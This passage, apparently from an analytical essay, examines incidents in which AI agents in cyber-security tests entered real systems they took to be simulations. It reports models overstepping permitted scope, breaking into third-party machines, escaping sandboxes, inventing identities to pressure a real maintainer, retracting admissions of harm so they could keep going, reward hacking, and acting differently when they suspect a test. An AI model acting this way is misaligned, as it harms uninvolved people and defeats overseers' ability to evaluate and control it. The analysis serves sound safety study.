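The model responded similarly in other replays. Anthropic waited until the model had admitted some chance of real harm, then asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7 per cent, it stopped or scaled down its actions. Lowering the stated probability of harm makes the action look acceptable but does not make it safer.

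Opus 4.7 gave higher figures. When Anthropic asked it what system it had entered, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. On that estimate, continuing would be a reasonable gamble only if the harm to an uninvolved company were less than three times as great as the benefit of solving the exercise.

Even if a ratio of 1,000 is too high, a ratio of ten is hard to defend here, because solving one more test exercise is worth very little and breaking into a company's database may harm many people who never agreed to take part. The choice matters because if the harm were only ten times the benefit, the limit would be about 9 per cent, and a model that put the chance at 5 per cent could continue.

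The models could also have checked whether their environments were real. Suppose an agent puts the probability that its environment is real at 5 per cent, and finding out before it decides reduces its payoff by *c*. Checking first is then worth 0.95 − *c*, which is better than stopping at once if *c* is less than 0.95, and better than continuing without checking if *c* is less than 50. Mythos 5 never tested systematically whether its environment was real. The research model did, but it misread the results.

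### Applying the three standards

By the fact-relative standard, all four models acted wrongly, because they entered real systems without permission. The other two standards distinguish between them.

| Model | By its evidence | By its stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Should have stopped, or found out whether it had permission | Could continue if it was sure of its permission, but not if it thought there was a 25% chance that the company was uninvolved |
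| Mythos 5 | Should have stopped before publishing the package | Could continue if it was certain of the simulation, but not if it had a 1% doubt |
| Research model | Should have stopped earlier than it did | Could continue while it was sure of the replica, then had to stop, as it did |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Should have considered whether the machine belonged to an outsider | Could continue, since it took the machine to be part of the exercise |

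The last column is the hardest to fill in. Each model's answers varied with the wording and timing of the question, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The early version of Opus 4.6 was the most consistent. In about 1 per cent of its written reasoning, it raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, and it never chose that answer when asked. It did nothing wrong by its own beliefs, but it never asked whether it had authorization, so it is in much the same position as the man who drinks from the glass in the garage.

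If Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation only because saying so let it finish the task, then it did not act on a false belief. Peter would call such an action defective. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed. There is much better evidence that the model was biased than that it was insincere.

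### Was this an operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software in which the tests run. Anthropic wrote that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. But in the same report, it wrote that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed about its environment". For example, the model tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register an account, which should have made it wonder whether this was still an exercise.

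The two claims can both be true only if the false belief does not fully excuse the conduct. English courts distinguish an honest mistake from a reasonable one, and a similar distinction applies here. A belief can be reasonable when the test begins and unreasonable a thousand actions later. Someone with a reasonable belief can also be reckless if she risks too much on it.

There is a good case for putting much of the responsibility on the people who ran the tests. If the environments had been sealed, the models would have harmed nobody. The models stuck to the task, did not try to hide what they had done, and in one case repeatedly tried to stop. Anthropic and Irregular also acted on a false belief, since they thought the environments had no internet access. According to Anthropic, checking the access paths beforehand or monitoring the tests could have revealed the error. The same calculation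 applies to them as to an agent that may be in a real situation. They were running systems built to attack whatever they could reach, and a check would have taken little effort.

Some failures look like plain mistakes. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that in October Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases in which its models had affected real websites. In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but not submit it. The model submitted it because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page. That belief explains the action without suggesting that the model was willing to disobey, though it could have been more careful about pressing the button.

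Outside commentators thought the July description was too generous to the models. Forkast, a trade publication, accepted that the infrastructure had failed but argued that the behaviour Anthropic had reported complicated that explanation. After the September assessment, noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* pointed out that Anthropic was now contradicting its earlier explanation. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko said that a company may face legal liability when its agents attack someone. The company might be liable even if the model's behaviour were excusable.

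By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause, but says the error also exposed a failure in the models. This seems right, because the misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real systems, and the false instruction explains why they did not expect to, but neither explains why Mythos 5 continued in so many reruns after writing that its target might be real.

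A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, makes the operational explanation harder to accept for Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes one failed attack in which the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

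Kumari reports that AISI then found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might do harm and continued anyway. In Anthropic's reruns, flatly telling the model that a system was real had been enough to keep it from carrying out its planned attack. The difference matters because earlier ignorance can't excuse an agent that continues once it has the missing fact. But the model may not have believed what it was told, since AISI also found that it often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning.

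Most of the detailed evidence about the other incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. It has engaged METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This goes further than some earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR staff worked only from the risk report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's long November report on Anthropic covered the use of AI in the company's research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

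### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic had begun its review because of an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their test was scored, not by stealing the answers.

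This looks more like a proxy objective than a false belief. The designers wanted to find out what the agents could do within the test. If the agents wanted a high score, they had a reason to study the scoring system wherever they could find it, whether or not they thought Hugging Face was simulated. Telling them that Hugging Face was real would not have removed that reason.

But the motive alone doesn't prove this. An agent that wanted to do what its designers intended might also study how they would score it, as a student might read the marking scheme to find out what an essay question means. We would need to know whether the agents would still have wanted the information after learning that their designers objected to their getting it this way. In testimony to the US Senate about the incident, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed the need for reliable information about what people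 have observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Investigators can observe the agents' actions and messages, but they have to infer a motive from them.

An experiment by Anthropic gives some indirect support to the proxy explanation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and told its models that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count as a solution. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. That version had been told that such exploits wouldn't count, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain its attacks. The experiment shows that training which rewards cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, though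 not that it did so in OpenAI's models.

### Better behaviour or better detection of tests?

Anthropic also tested whether its newer models would repeat what Mythos 5 had done. It simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

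In every harmful run, the newer models had first stated that the environment was simulated, and they were right. It is therefore hard to know what the figures imply about real situations. If a model never acts harmfully when it thinks the situation is real, then:

rate of harmful runs = share of runs it takes to be simulated × share of those in which it acts harmfully

Suppose a model acts harmfully only when it believes it is in a simulation, and then half the time. If it takes 60 per cent of test runs to be simulated, it will act harmfully in 30 per cent of them. If it mistakes only 10 per cent of real situations for simulations, its rate of harmful action there will be 5 per cent. But if an impossible task makes it suspect a simulation as often as it did in testing, that rate will rise to 30 per cent. Testers can measure the test figures, but the risk to people outside the test depends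 on how often the model mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, like the agent that goes to the coin only while it thinks an overseer is checking. METR uses the term *evaluation awareness* for a system's ability to detect that it is being evaluated.

Anthropic credits the improvement to training. It has repaired or removed training environments that rewarded cheating, and added others with impossible tasks, where the model earns a reward only by accepting that the task can't be done. To check this explanation, it took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it further with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is the least biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such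 environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it thought they made the model lazy. Employees found the resulting model more usable, but Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning in simulated tests, but it can't show how much of the improvement carries over to real situations. It is also unclear how unusual Mythos 5 was. Anthropic describes it as an apparent outlier, and in replays from one point in the AISI test, it began the attack on the software project 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. But Kumari reports that AISI pointed to other models that had carried out similar unauthorized attacks in simulations, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one model and one training decision.

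Results also vary widely between tests. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had not tried to escape from its test environment in one set of coding tasks. A later test used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 21 per cent of these scenarios, Mythos 5 in 39 per cent and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The exception was Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

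Real use can provide evidence that tests can't. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In January, an early version of the model had broken into a third party's machine during a test, and nobody noticed until August. The incident was not a catastrophe and did not involve the released model, but it shows that an overseer who relies on the absence of known incidents must also consider how likely she would have been to hear of one.
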